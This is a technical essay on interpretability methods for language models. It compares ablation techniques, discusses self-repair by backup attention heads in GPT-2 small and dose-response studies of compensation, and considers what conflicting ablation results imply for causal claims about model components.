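Rushing and Nanda estimate that rescaling offsets about 30% of a head's direct effect on the tokens where that effect is largest. They describe the estimate as directional because a few extreme tokens dominated the average until each token's percentage was limited to between 0 and 100. Setting negative percentages to zero also raises the average. Elsewhere they call the 30% a share of self-repair, which is a different quantity. For example, if self-repair offsets 60% of a direct effect and rescaling offsets 30%, rescaling accounts for half of the self-repair.

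Normalization explains much less in other settings. Ahmad and colleagues found that it accounted for at most 4.5% of the response they studied. *Conditional Co-Ablation* reports that the IOI backup heads kept about 80% of the growth in their effects when the normalization factors stayed at their original values.

Rushing and Nanda suggest holding normalization fixed during an ablation, or avoiding zero ablation. Holding normalization fixed makes sense when measuring what a head contributes. An engineer who plans to delete the head should let normalization change, because it will also change in the smaller model.

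### Why the measurements conflict

A toy model shows how compensation can produce contradictory results. Component A adds 2 to the score, component B responds to A's output, and the rest of the model adds 1. In one version, B is a backup that adds 0.8 for every unit missing from A's output, so it adds nothing when A is intact. In the other, B is an eraser that always adds −0.7 times A's output.

| Experiment | Score with a backup | Score with an eraser |
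|---|---|---|
| No ablation | 3.0 | 1.6 |
| Zero A, let B respond | 2.6 | 1.0 |
| Zero A, hold B at its original output | 1.0 | −0.4 |
| Zero B only | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| Zero both | 1.0 | 1.0 |

A's direct effect is 2 in both versions, and zeroing A while holding B fixed gives this value. When B can respond, the total effect of zeroing A is only 0.4 if B is a backup and 0.6 if B is an eraser, so A would rank far lower by total effect than by direct effect.

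Zeroing B, both alone and together with A, shows whether B is a backup or an eraser. If B is a backup, zeroing A alone lowers the score by 0.4, zeroing B alone has no effect, and zeroing both lowers the score by 2. If B is an eraser, zeroing it alone raises the score, and zeroing both lowers the score no more than zeroing A alone does.

Whether a backup activates can also depend on the replacement value. Suppose A outputs 2 on half of all prompts and 0 on the rest, and a backup adds 2 whenever A's output is below 0.5. On a prompt where A outputs 2, zeroing A activates the backup and the score stays at 3. Mean ablation sets A to 1, which doesn't activate the backup, and the score falls to 2. Here mean ablation does more damage than zero ablation, the reverse of what happens when zeroing removes a constant that the model needs. Ahmad and colleagues argue that real compensation is usually a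 fixed opposition already present in the intact model, with no such threshold.

Researchers also disagree about what to hold fixed when measuring a head's direct effect. In Wang and colleagues' path patching, the other attention heads keep their original outputs but the MLPs recompute. If a late MLP erases what the head wrote, path patching therefore counts the erasure as part of the head's direct effect, while McGrath and colleagues count it as compensation. This difference alone can lead two papers to report different direct effects for the same head.

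*Conditional Co-Ablation* reports such measurements for the IOI task. Ablating the three name movers lowered the logit difference only from 2.57 to 2.29, while the eight backups' combined direct effect rose from 0.57 to 1.68. Holding the backups at their original outputs after the ablation lowered the logit difference by a further 0.57. This is about half the 1.11 increase in the backups' direct effect, perhaps because other components compensated when the backups were held fixed.

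The backup heads responded specifically to the loss of the name movers. The researchers searched 5,000 random sets of three heads for those most similar to the name movers in depth, in the damage their removal caused, and in how much it changed the model's output, and kept the 16 closest matches. After removing either the name movers or a matched set, they ranked the other heads by how much their ablation effects grew. A documented backup head outranked a random other head 94% of the time when the name movers were removed, but only 40% of the time when a matched set was removed.

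Evidence from other mechanisms is weaker. In 11 of 12 tests, growth in a head's ablation effect agreed with its measured share of the repair, but the average rank correlation was only 0.12.

### Knocking out whole groups

Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured each backup's total effect before and after ablating all three name movers. They ablated heads by inserting activations from ABC prompts. The last column is the original effect plus the change they report.

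| Head | Behavior in the intact model | Effect, name movers intact | Effect, name movers ablated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10.10 | Like a name mover | 0.113 | 0.098 |
| 10.1 | Like a name mover | 0.110 | 0.127 |
| 9.0 | Like a name mover | −0.024 | −0.015 |
| 10.6 | Like a name mover | 0.177 | 0.274 |
| 10.2 | Attends to both names equally | 0.052 | 0.312 |
| 11.9 | Attends to both names equally | 0.045 | 0.111 |
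| 11.2 | Attends to the first "John" | −0.359 | 0.237 |
| 9.7 | Attends to the second "John" | 0.336 | 0.364 |

A head's normal behavior seems to predict poorly whether it will compensate. Removing the name movers hardly changes the effects of three of the four heads that resemble them, but head 10.2 becomes six times as important, although it doesn't behave like a name mover in the intact model. The changes in the eight heads' effects add up to a net increase of 1.06, and more than half of that comes from head 11.2, which normally reduces performance on the task.

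These results don't show that Wang and colleagues were wrong about the three heads, because they measured direct effects, while the results here are total effects, which later heads can offset. Head 9.0 must have had a direct effect above the 2% threshold to join the group, yet its total effect here is close to zero. The threshold also applied to the size of a head's effect after the knockout, not to how much the effect grew, so a head whose effect stayed the same could pass. The replacement values also differ. Values from a single ABC prompt make the name movers copy an unrelated name, which may suppress some backups, whereas a mean over many prompts contains no particular name.

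As a group, the heads outside the circuit don't compensate for its loss, because they favor the wrong name without it. GPT-2 small normally favors the right name by a logit difference of about 3.6. Ablating all 144 heads lowered that difference by 3.68, which left almost no preference, while ablating only the circuit's 26 heads lowered it by about 4.7, which made the model favor the wrong name. The larger ablation did less damage on 860 of 1,000 prompt pairs.

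Wang and colleagues tested for missing components using a criterion they call completeness. They removed the same heads from the circuit and the full model, then checked whether both still performed about equally well. A circuit that omits a backup should fail this test, because the full model will do better than the circuit without the main heads. The IOI circuit passed for random sets of heads and for whole functional groups. But a search for the worst sets found gaps of up to 3.09, or 87% of the original logit difference, so even a circuit that includes the eight backups misses much of the model's behavior under ablation.

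### What a null result means

If ablating a component changes nothing, the model doesn't need it while the other components are intact. This isn't the same as the model not using it. The component may be one of several kinds:

- It contributes to the answer, and other components offset its loss, as with the name movers.
- It is idle, but would contribute if another component were missing.
- It has helpful and harmful effects that cancel.
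- It really does play no part in the task.

Measurements of single components in the intact model can't always distinguish a backup component from one that never matters. *Conditional Co-Ablation* proves this by constructing one of each, with the same activations, the same gradients and no effect when ablated alone. The backup starts to matter as soon as another component is missing.

Measuring a component's direct effect, or holding later components fixed, can reveal a contribution that compensation hides. An idle backup has no direct effect to measure, so researchers have to ablate other components with it to find it. GPT-2 small's 144 heads form 10,296 pairs and 487,344 sets of three. Larger models have many more possible groups, so researchers can test only a small fraction of them. Researchers who claim that a model doesn't use a component should therefore specify which other components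 they ablated with it.

Rushing and Nanda are fairly optimistic about circuit searches, because self-repair is usually incomplete and a few components matter far more than the rest. A head that loses half its measured effect will often still stand out. Heads near the threshold are easier to miss, especially if compensation is stronger for some than for others. The 5% drop from removing all three name movers also shows that, on a narrow task, even the most important heads can have almost no measured effect.

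A large direct effect doesn't show how much a component contributes in the intact model either. In the toy model with the eraser, A writes 2 into the stream and the eraser removes 1.4, so A adds only 0.6 to the answer even when nothing is ablated. With the backup, A contributes the full 2 in the intact model, and its total effect is small only because the backup compensates once A is removed.

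## Ablations as different strengths of one intervention

A single ablation can't show whether a later component began compensating because of the damage or was already opposing the ablated component. Ahmad and colleagues vary the strength of the ablation to distinguish the two cases. On their account, zero, mean and resample ablation are the same intervention at different strengths, and the strength depends on the data rather than on the researcher's choice.

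### The dose of a replacement value

The scale needs two prompts with opposite answers, such as a true statement and a false one. Let $a$ be the component's activation on the current prompt and $a'$ its activation on the partner prompt. The midpoint and the contrast are

$$m = \frac{a+a'}{2}, \qquad \Delta = a'-a.$$

If a researcher replaces the activation with $v$, the dose is

$$\lambda(v) = \frac{2(m-v)}{\Delta}.$$

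A dose of +1 leaves the activation unchanged, 0 puts it halfway between the two prompts, and −1 swaps in the partner's activation.

If the component from the earlier examples has the value 6 on one prompt and 4 on the other, the midpoint is 5. The contrast is −2 when the current prompt is the one that gives 6, and +2 when it is the one that gives 4.

| Replacement | Dose when the prompt gives 6 | Dose when the prompt gives 4 |
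|---|---|---|
| None | +1 | +1 |
| Mean, 5 | 0 | 0 |
| The partner's activation | −1 | −1 |
| A random activation, 6 or 4 | +1 or −1 | +1 or −1 |
| Zero | −5 | +5 |

Mean ablation removes the signal that distinguishes the two prompts. Zero ablation reverses this signal far beyond its natural range on one prompt and exaggerates it on the other. Resampling either leaves the signal unchanged or swaps it for the other prompt's. Its average strength is the same as mean ablation's, but its effect on a single prompt is much less predictable.

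A large dose doesn't always mean a large disturbance, because the formula divides by the contrast. If the two prompts give 5.01 and 4.99 and the reference mean is 5.1, mean ablation has a dose of +10 on the first prompt, although the activation moves by only 0.09. Ahmad and colleagues calculated doses of up to 5.1 in absolute value for mean ablation in real models, even though the average was near zero.

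Zero ablation and mean ablation each give later components a single value across both prompts, so they differ only in that zero ablation also removes the constant of 5. If a later component responds linearly to the dose, with the same slope on both prompts, the effects of −5 and +5 cancel, and zero ablation has the same average effect as mean ablation. If the two averages differ on balanced pairs, the response must be nonlinear or must differ between the prompts.

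### How later components respond

Ahmad and colleagues measured the response in four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters: Llama-3, Gemma-2, Qwen2.5 and Mistral. The models judged whether factual statements were true or false. Each false statement was a true one with a single attribute replaced. The researchers kept the pairs that a model judged correctly, between 478 and 598 per model. Their score was the logits of words for the right verdict minus the logits of words for the wrong one.

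They first looked for the neurons that carry the verdict, which they call the core. The core was one neuron in Llama and two in each of the other models. Swapping in the partner's activations lowered the score by 52.7% to 56.6%. These figures probably overstate how much the score would fall without the core's information, since a swap also inserts the wrong verdict. If the score falls linearly with the dose, a neutral dose would lower it by half as much, or 26% to 28%.

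They then studied 81 later units, meaning neurons and single directions in the output of attention heads or MLPs. They chose units whose weights raise or lower the logits of words such as "true", "false" and "wrong". To measure a unit's contribution at a given dose, they replaced its activation with the one from the partner prompt and recorded how far the score fell. They gave the core mirrored doses on the two prompts, which kept its two activations equally far from the midpoint, on opposite sides.

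They describe the contribution of unit $r$ as

$$E_r(\lambda) = \text{own}_r + \gamma_r\lambda,$$

where $\text{own}_r$ is the contribution at a neutral dose and $\gamma_r$ is the slope. A unit with a positive slope is a relay, which passes the core's signal on. A unit with a negative slope is a counterweight, whose contribution rises as the core's signal weakens.

The slope was reliably different from zero for 68 of the 81 units. Of these, 52 were counterweights and 16 were relays. The researchers selected the units for their vocabulary, so the proportion of counterweights may be quite different among other units.

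A nonzero slope doesn't establish a straight line, so Ahmad and colleagues also tested the line's predictions. They fitted the line at doses of +1, 0 and −1, then measured the contributions at +0.5 and −0.5. The predictions explained from 65% of the variance in Mistral to 91% in Llama. However, joining neighboring measurements gave about a quarter of the line's squared error, and a quadratic curve gave about a sixth. The response is therefore smooth and roughly straight, but it does curve.

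The line also fails outside the natural range. The table shows one counterweight in Mistral's layer 31, measured on true statements. Its weights promote the word "false".

| Dose | Contribution on the fitted line | Measured contribution |
|---|---|---|
| +1 | −0.80 | −0.77 |
| −1 | −0.01 | 0.02 |
| −3 | 0.79 | 1.09 |
| −5 | 1.59 | 1.49 |
| −7 | 2.39 | 1.44 |

The measured contribution levels off after −5 while the line keeps rising. For most units, the line stopped fitting somewhere beyond −1. Zero ablation often applies doses well outside the range where the line fits, so the law can't reliably predict its effect.

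### Released opposition or several mechanisms?

The Mistral neuron lowers the score by 0.77 when nothing is ablated and, according to the fitted line, by 0.40 at a neutral dose. Anyone who only compared the model before and after ablation would count this rise of about 0.4 in the neuron's contribution as compensation, but the neuron still opposes the verdict, only less strongly. Ahmad and colleagues conclude that compensation in general is a weakening of opposition already active in the intact model.

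The weights provide some evidence that the connection exists before any ablation. Ahmad and colleagues measured how closely the direction a core neuron writes matches the directions later units read. Closer matches tended to come with steeper slopes, with rank correlations between 0.55 and 0.82 in the four models. But the match predicted a unit's contribution in the intact model about as well as it predicted the slope, and it didn't distinguish relays from counterweights.

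A negative slope doesn't always mean opposition, though. For another Mistral neuron, the fitted line is

$$E_r(\lambda) = 0.095 - 0.093\lambda.$$

This neuron contributes almost nothing in the intact model and 0.095 at a neutral dose. Ahmad and colleagues count it as a counterweight, yet it behaves like the dormant backups of *Conditional Co-Ablation*, which have little effect until the main components are gone. It is sensitive to the core all along, but it does not oppose the core in the intact model, so ablation has no opposition to remove. The two accounts therefore disagree only about components that do not respond to the core until its signal is lost, and Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge that such components may exist.

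The same question arises for indirect object identification (IOI) in GPT-2 small. The core was the name movers 9.6 and 9.9, and the two prompts were identical except that the names were swapped. Ten of the heads studied were in later layers, where the change could affect them. Seven of the ten followed the law, all as counterweights. Head 10.7, the copy-suppression head, had a slope of −0.89, seven times as steep as the next steepest.

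Heads 11.2 and 10.2 had the steepest slopes among the backup name movers. They are also the two backups whose effects grew most when Vaidyanathan and colleagues ablated the name movers, so the two experiments agree on them. But the slopes of backups 10.1 and 10.6 were indistinguishable from zero, and the response of the negative name mover 11.10 was curved. The curve straightened when the researchers added head 10.7 to the core, which suggests that 11.10 had been responding to the name movers largely through 10.7. (One of the seven successes, head 11.6, isn't among the eight backups that Wang and colleagues identified, although Ahmad and colleagues label it as one.)

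Rushing and Nanda concluded that self-repair is noisy and unlikely to have a single clear mechanism. Ahmad and colleagues attribute much of the noise to uncontrolled doses. If a resampled activation comes from a prompt with the same answer, the dose is near +1 and later components hardly respond, but if the prompt has the opposite answer, the dose is near −1 and they respond strongly. For the core neurons, the variance of the dose under resampling was between 1.35 and 2.48, whereas an even mixture of +1 and −1 would have a variance of 1.

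This is a plausible source of noise, but the true-or-false experiment doesn't show how much of Rushing and Nanda's noise it explains. They ablated heads on ordinary text, where most tokens have no opposite prompt and the dose is undefined. The neurons they found erasing a head's output do fit the new account well, since an eraser that responds to $x$ with $-0.7x$ is a counterweight. So does their finding that when they added a head's output back into the stream that the same head reads, some heads reduced their direct effect in proportion to the amount added.

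The two papers' figures for the final renormalization also differ widely, at about 30% and at most 4.5%. The lower figure comes from Ahmad and colleagues, who checked one counterweight in each of three models. In half of their comparisons, rescaling would have changed the contribution in the wrong direction. Rescaling multiplies every contribution by a positive number, so it can't turn an opposing unit into a helpful one.

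These results are compatible because deleting a large output usually shortens the residual stream, while swapping it for one of similar size doesn't have to. At large doses, the stream even became longer on true statements in Gemma and Qwen. Ahmad and colleagues say that their 4.5% limit doesn't apply to deletion. Renormalization therefore remains a second mechanism under zero ablation, and possibly under mean and resample ablation too.

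### One number or a vector

A neuron's activation is a single number, so every replacement lies on the line through its two natural values. Expressing an ablation as a dose therefore only changes the units. A head's output, however, is a vector, so a replacement can also differ from the natural outputs in directions that the dose doesn't measure.

Suppose a head outputs (6, 3) on the current prompt and (4, 3) on its partner prompt. One later component reads the first number, and another reads the sum of the two. The table gives the dose each component receives.

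| Replacement | Component that reads the first number | Component that reads the sum |
|---|---|---|
| (5, 3), the midpoint | 0 | 0 |
| (5, 0) | 0 | −3 |
| (0, 0) | −5 | −8 |

The midpoint is neutral for both components, but zeroing the head gives each component a different dose. The replacement (5, 0) is neutral for one component and strongly reverses the other. No single number can describe these ablations, so zero, mean and resample ablation of a head may disagree for reasons unrelated to strength. A mean over a wider set of prompts can also differ from the midpoint in the second number.

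This could affect the IOI result because the name movers may send a signal that a name has already been copied, regardless of which name it is. Exchanging "Mary" and "John" would leave that signal largely unchanged, so it would be part of the midpoint and remain at every dose. A backup triggered by the loss of this signal would then show no slope, even if it responds strongly when a researcher zeroes the name movers. This possibility fits McDougall and colleagues' evidence that most backups respond to a part of the name movers' output other than the one that promotes the right name.

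Ahmad and colleagues' main evidence comes from one task, in which they measured the verdict at one token position. IOI adds a second task, but like the first, it has two competing answers at one position. With three or more possible answers, even a single neuron can have a different dose for each later component, because components may compare different pairs of answers.

Larger changes can also produce a very different response. In *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024) changed the whole residual stream, rather than one neuron, at the last token, after the first layer. They moved it in 50 equal steps from its value on one prompt to its value on another and measured how far the model's final activation had moved. In Qwen2-0.5B, the response was nearly linear when the prompts were similar, such as two sentences ending in "a cloud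 of mist" and "a cloud of dust".

For dissimilar prompts, such as "The house at the end of the street was very" and the same prompt with "in" instead of "very", the final activation hardly changed at first, then jumped, then hardly changed again. Across 1,000 pairs of unrelated prompts, the curves were steeper in larger models and became steeper during training. The straight lines in the true-or-false task may therefore depend on changing only one or two neurons between closely matched prompts.

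### What a graded sweep adds

A graded sweep measures the effect at several doses instead of one, so it can distinguish explanations that agree at both ends. Suppose one backup contributes $0.5 - 0.5\lambda$ at dose $\lambda$, while another contributes 0.5 at doses below 0.25 and nothing otherwise. Both contribute 0 in the intact model ($\lambda = 1$) and 0.5 under mean ablation ($\lambda = 0$). At a dose of 0.5, the first contributes 0.25 and the second contributes nothing.

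A sweep also shows whether one number can reasonably summarize the response. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) added directions associated with five moral foundations at different strengths in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. A straight line explained at least 90% of the variance for each foundation, so a slope describes these responses well. A slope would be a poor summary of the jumps that Janiak and colleagues found. If such a jump occurs near the midpoint, two versions of mean ablation with slightly different reference prompts could give opposite results.

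Researchers can use a sweep to compare ablation methods at equal strength. They can measure the effect at doses such as +1, 0.5, 0, −0.5 and −1, calculate the dose of each conventional ablation on each prompt, and check whether its effect falls on the same curve. If mean ablation of a head has a dose of 0 but its effect differs from the sweep's result at 0, something other than dose must explain the difference. Zeroing will often fall outside the measured range. In that case, the earlier test that removes a component's constant in small steps is more useful, because it changes the average output while preserving the contrast.

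If a component switches on abruptly, but at a different dose for each pair, the average over many pairs can still be a straight line. If the switching points were spread evenly between +1 and −1, a quarter of the pairs would have switched by 0.5, half by 0 and three-quarters by −0.5. Ahmad and colleagues fitted their lines to averages over hundreds of pairs, so the straight lines alone don't rule out thresholds on individual prompts.

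## What conflicting verdicts show about a claim

Once a researcher has ruled out sampling error and knows how strongly each ablation disturbed the component, they still have to work out what the conflict means for the claim under test. "This component matters" can mean several different things, and a good test of one may be a poor test of another.

### Five claims and their tests

| Claim | Test | Result that counts against it |
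|---|---|---|
| The model needs the component to be there | Zero the component | Performance survives |
| The model needs the component's information about the current input | Replace its output with a constant, such as the mean or the least harmful value | Performance survives |
| The component carries a particular content, such as the repeated name | Patch from a prompt that differs only in that content | The output doesn't change as the content predicts |
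| Restoring the component is enough | Denoise it | The right answer doesn't return |
| The component or circuit alone is responsible | Ablate everything else, then separately ablate only this | Performance falls in the first test or survives in the second |

The first two claims are about what the model needs, and compensation can make that differ from what it uses. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability*, an entry on theories that explain causes as ways of changing their effects, draws a similar distinction between total and direct causes. If X raises Y directly and lowers it by the same amount through Z, changing X never changes Y, so X is not a total cause of Y. But X is a direct cause, because changing it would change Y if Z stayed fixed.

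Miller and colleagues distinguish four tests for whole circuits. The table shows these tests applied to a two-input gate when the proposed circuit includes only one of the inputs.

| Test | Expected if the circuit is right | One input of an AND gate | One input of an OR gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ablate the circuit in the original run | Model fails | Pass | Fail |
| Restore the circuit in the counterfactual run | Model succeeds | Fail | Pass |
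| Ablate everything else in the original run | Model succeeds | Fail | Pass |
| Restore everything else in the counterfactual run | Model still fails | Pass | Fail |

Both circuits are incomplete, and each passes two of the four tests. A researcher who ran only the third test, the usual measure of faithfulness, would reject half of the AND gate but accept half of the OR gate.

The second and third tests put the gate in the same state in this small example, but they can differ in a real model. Miller and colleagues point out that restoring a circuit in the counterfactual run lets information from the original prompt leave the circuit and reach the output through connections outside it. Ablating everything else in the original run blocks those connections. A circuit can therefore be enough to restore the answer without being solely responsible for it.

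### When a conflict refutes a claim

Whether a conflict refutes a claim depends on which replacements the claim covers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example. Suppose X is 1.5, and Y equals 3 only when X is exactly 1.5. The statement "if X were set between 1 and 3, Y would be 3" is false on the interventionist reading, because it has to hold for every value it covers and setting X to 2 would give a different result.

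Zeroing an attention head may break a task even though replacing the head's output with some other constant leaves performance intact.

- "The model can't do the task without this head's information about the input" is false. Every constant removes that information, and the model succeeded with one of them.
- "Zeroing this head breaks the task" is still true, since it covers only one replacement.
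- "Removing this head breaks the task" is underspecified. It is true if removing means zeroing, and false if it means removing information.

A single sound ablation with a real effect refutes the claim that a component plays no part in a task, no matter how many other ablations have no effect. But an effect that depends on a hidden pathway doesn't refute a claim about how the model normally works.

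A comparative claim can also hold when ablation methods disagree about the size of effects. Li and Subramani's main claim, a contrast between two kinds of circuit, held under both zero and mean ablation even though some measured effects changed by ten points or more.

### One correct measure of importance

Li and Janson make the best case for choosing a single method. They start from a question: how well could the model have done the task without this component? They then derive four requirements for the ablation:

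1. It should measure performance by how closely the ablated model matches the full model's predictions on the task.
2. It should change only the component's value and leave the rest of the model alone.
3. The replacement should contain no information about the current input.
4. Among all such replacements, it should use the one that does the least damage.

The fourth requirement follows from the word "could". If the model does well with one uninformative replacement and badly with another, the worse result understates how well the model could have done. Only optimal ablation meets all four requirements.

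Optimal ablation is also more practical because it needs only a set of ordinary prompts. Counterfactual prompts must be designed for each task to match the originals closely while leaving out the information under study. Li and Janson doubt that suitable pairs exist for every task, especially for more general behaviors. A counterfactual prompt also shares most of its words with the original, so its activations may still contain information that the ablation was supposed to remove.

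This argument is strong if the question is the right one, but other methods can answer different questions. An engineer who wants to delete a head needs to know how the model performs when the head's output is set to zero, and using the least harmful constant instead would underestimate the damage. A researcher who wants to know whether a head carries a name needs to insert another name and see whether the model's output changes to match. In that test, the damage that Li and Janson call spoofing is evidence that the head carries the name.

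Optimal ablation depends on the choice of prompts, as mean ablation does. Its constant can preserve anything all the prompts share, such as the fact that they are Python code.

Li and Janson acknowledge that even the best constant may mislead the model somewhat, since every value a component can take may convey some information. Their measure is therefore best read as an upper limit on the damage from lost information. A low value is good evidence that the model doesn't need this information, but a high value doesn't show how much of the damage comes from the constant itself.

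### The method as part of the task

Miller and colleagues think many conflicts aren't contradictions. On this view, both results for the disputed edge in their compiled model are correct, and a researcher only has to decide which task to study.

They conclude that researchers who describe a circuit as a set of edges should test it by ablating edges. If the circuit includes only certain token positions, the test should include only those positions too. Most other choices have no clearly correct option, so researchers should state which task they expect the circuit to perform.

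This view can excuse too much, though, because a researcher whose circuit fails under one ablation can always say that the ablation tested a different task. To prevent this, the researcher should say before the experiment what information the replacement is meant to preserve, and then check that it does.

The view also can't explain every conflict that Miller and colleagues found. They say that mean and resample ablation both remove whatever varies across the reference prompts and preserve whatever is constant, so the two should set the same task when they use the same reference prompts. But on the indirect object identification (IOI) circuit, resampling gave significantly lower scores than mean ablation when they ablated nodes. A change of task could not cause that difference, though wrong content, curvature in later layers or unnatural combinations of activations could.

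When two methods conflict, a researcher can compare two replacements that preserve the same information, such as a component's average activation over a set of prompts and activations drawn at random from the same set. If the conflict disappears, the original methods probably defined the task differently. If it remains, another factor is contributing.

### The difference as a measurement

The gap between two ablation methods can be treated as data because it follows a pattern. Guo and colleagues found that swapping the first MLP's output in GPT-2 small did more damage than zeroing it on factual recall, but less on IOI. On IOI, the layers where swapping did the most damage relative to zeroing were attention layers 9 and 10. Individual prompts showed the same reversal. Swapping the first MLP changed the answer to a factual prompt but left the answer to an IOI prompt largely intact, while swapping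 attention layer 9 did the opposite. If the gap were only an artefact of zeroing, it would be hard to explain why it moves to different layers when the task changes.

Guo and colleagues conclude that the contrast describes a component's role in a particular task rather than a fixed property of it. Vaidyanathan and colleagues take a similar view of the gap between noising and denoising.

The gap between noising and denoising is easier to interpret than the gap between swapping and zeroing, because it is exactly the interaction term. Swapping and zeroing differ in several ways at once, and Guo and colleagues' contrast can change sign when only the constant part of the output changes.

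Guo and colleagues try to exclude unnatural activations by discarding any component whose swap or zero index is above 1, such as the first attention layer on a task that involves continuing repeated sequences. The rule has a theoretical basis for swaps, since an ideal swap index can't exceed 1, but it is less convincing for zeros. Suppose a model outputs the value of a component that is 4 or 6 with equal chance. The zero index is then 26/2 = 13, and the rule would exclude the component because its mean is large, even though the output depends on it linearly.

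Artificial models may not help much in testing these interpretations. Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured interactions in 129 small transformers compiled from programs. In 99 of them, every interaction was smaller than 0.00001. A method that interprets the gap correctly and one that ignores it would perform equally well on those models, so a good score on them is little evidence that a method works on trained models.

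### Invariance under a change of method

Another argument, which draws on the philosopher James Woodward's account of causation, is that a causal claim should still hold when the method changes. In *Explanation and Invariance in the Special Sciences*, Woodward (2000) argues that a relationship can explain something only if it is invariant, meaning that it still holds under at least some interventions. A falling barometer reading predicts a storm, but moving the needle by hand doesn't cause one. The relationship doesn't hold under intervention, so the reading doesn't explain the storm.

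Mechanistic Validity's *A04 — Woodward Interventionism*, an online guide to testing claims about neural networks, applies this account to ablation. It treats strong disagreement between zero, mean, resample and noise ablation as a violation of invariance, and measures that disagreement by how much a component's rank varies across the methods. It also suggests that zero ablation may not be a proper intervention, because an unnatural zero value can trigger nonlinear effects in normalization and attention.

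Woodward sets four conditions for an intervention. Applied to ablation, they are roughly as follows:

- The ablation changes the component's activation, and the whole change is due to the ablation.
- The claim under test predicts that this change will alter the output.
- The ablation affects the output only through the component.
- The ablation isn't correlated with other causes of the output.

None of these conditions requires a natural value. Normalization and later attention heads lie between the component and the output, so effects that pass through them are effects of the component rather than a separate route, as the guide suggests. Zeroing coordinates after the output matrix has mixed the heads does violate the third condition, because it changes every head's contribution, not just one.

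The first two conditions are more restrictive than they look. In the 4-or-6 example, half of all random draws leave the activation unchanged, so they aren't interventions. And a claim such as "this head copies the name it attends to" predicts what happens if the head receives a different name, but not what happens if it outputs zeros. Zeroing the head therefore doesn't test that claim, even though it can be a good intervention.

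The fourth condition seems to exclude activation patching, since researchers build the counterfactual prompt from the original. But a researcher can hold the other causes fixed by running the network twice on the same prompt, with and without the patch. This isn't possible in a drug trial, where a correlation between the treatment and the patients' health would be a serious problem because no patient can both take the drug and not take it.

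Some philosophers also require that an intervention be possible. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy interprets this loosely, requiring only that we can work out what would happen if the intervention occurred. For example, there may be no physical process that can move the moon without disturbing the tides in some other way, but we can still use physics to predict what would happen if one did. Ablation easily meets this standard, because a researcher can set the activation to zero and run the network.

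Off-distribution replacements are therefore legitimate interventions on Woodward's account. Whether a failure under one of them counts against a claim depends on how far the claim is meant to extend. Woodward uses the term "domain of invariance" for the range of changes over which a relationship holds, and says this range needn't include every intervention. So a claim about how a model processes ordinary text can be true even if it fails under zero ablation.

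In the blog post *Invariance and Distinctions Within Causation*, Woodward adds that invariance comes in degrees, although X either causes Y or doesn't. Shooting someone through the heart would cause death in almost any circumstances. Dropping a piece of paper from a tall building may cause it to land on a certain spot, but a slightly different wind would have carried it elsewhere. Both are causes, but the first relationship is more useful because it holds in more situations. A component whose effect appears under only one natural replacement may likewise be a cause that depends heavily on circumstances, rather than a mere correlate like the barometer.

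Mechanistic Validity also recommends adding noise of 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 standard deviations to a component. It treats a smooth, steady decline in performance as a sign of invariance, and a threshold as a sign that the relationship is fragile or confounded. But a relationship with a threshold can be just as stable as a linear one, as a light switch is reliable without being gradual. Noise of four standard deviations is also likely to create the unnatural activations the guide warns about.

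A better rule is that a claim should hold under every change of method that its wording covers. A claim about the information a component carries should hold for different uninformative replacements within the model's normal range. It doesn't have to hold when a researcher also removes a constant, unless the claim says that the constant doesn't matter.

### Patterns of conflict

The table lists five common patterns. Several causes can operate at once, so one experiment may not settle the matter.

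| Pattern | Candidate causes | Experiments that separate them |
|---|---|---|
| Large effect under zero, small under mean | The model needs a constant; all the reference prompts share the relevant signal; zero creates an unnatural state; increases and decreases cancel under mean ablation | Average over prompts without the signal; remove the mean in small steps; hold later neurons within their normal range; compare squared effects |
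| Large effect under resample, small under zero | Wrong content misleads later components; the output varies around a mean near zero; zero activates a backup | Check whether resampling does more than twice the squared damage of mean ablation; use donors that share the content; hold later components fixed while zeroing |
| Noising and denoising opposed | The component needs others or duplicates them; the counterfactual prompt lacks something the component works on; later components compensate | Ablate suspected partners together; change only one detail of the prompt; hold later components fixed |
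| Small effect alone, large jointly | The components are redundant; one becomes active when the other is missing; ablating many components breaks the model in general | Ablate one while holding the other at its original output; ablate other groups of similar size and importance |
| Sign reversal | Sampling error; the component helps in one context and hurts in another; the final normalization rescales the output; the replacement itself favors an answer | Test both signs on the same prompts; split the prompts into groups; hold normalization fixed; try several replacement values |

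For the fourth pattern, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a test from genetics. Suppose one group of genes produces a trait, and a second group takes over if the first stops working. Switching off the first group alone would have no visible effect. A geneticist can instead disable the second group and switch the first on and off, then disable the first and switch the second on and off. If the trait changes in both experiments, each group can produce it. The same two experiments work for a name mover and its backup.

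Intervening on two components together can also have a larger effect than the sum of their separate effects even when there is no dormant backup. In models where two neurons carried the verdict on whether a statement was true, Ahmad and colleagues found that mild interventions on both shifted later units by more than the two separate shifts combined. They explain that when a researcher intervenes on only one neuron, the other still carries part of the signal.

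Two methods can give effects of opposite sign without either being wrong, because a cause can have opposite effects in different circumstances. Vaidyanathan and colleagues cite a medical study in which drinking alcohol seemed to promote infection with a stomach bacterium in younger people and prevent it in older ones. They found a similar reversal in head 10.7 of GPT-2 small, whose effect went from −1.25 to +0.27 after they ablated the name movers. They used the same method for both measurements, so the reversal came from the state of the other heads.

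### Head 12.3 in Gemma-2-2B

The opening example, an attention head with conflicting results under zero and mean ablation, comes from a spare-time experiment published on LessWrong in May 2026. The researcher trained a sparse autoencoder on the residual stream after layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google. The autoencoder had 16,384 learned features and kept only the 100 strongest at each position.

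The test prompts were 2,000 sequences of the form A B … A, where the model should predict B. The researcher looked for the feature whose average activation on these prompts most exceeded its average on matched control prompts. This feature, F15289, responds to the second occurrence of a repeated word or phrase, as in "not too hot, not too cold". To find its source, the researcher ablated each attention head in layer 12 in turn. The table gives the published changes in the feature.

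| Head in layer 12 | Zero ablation | Mean ablation |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | −57% | +7% |
| 6 | −12% | +1% |
| 0 | −19% | +4% |
| 2 | about 0% | +14% |

The researcher had drafted a write-up saying that head 3 drives the feature, but abandoned that claim after trying mean ablation. On this interpretation, zeroing the head had put the model into a state that never occurred in training, while mean ablation removed only the head's variation, which was the intended test. The researcher thought it somewhat more likely that many heads each contribute a little, but did not rule out that several heads can each supply the feature without the others.

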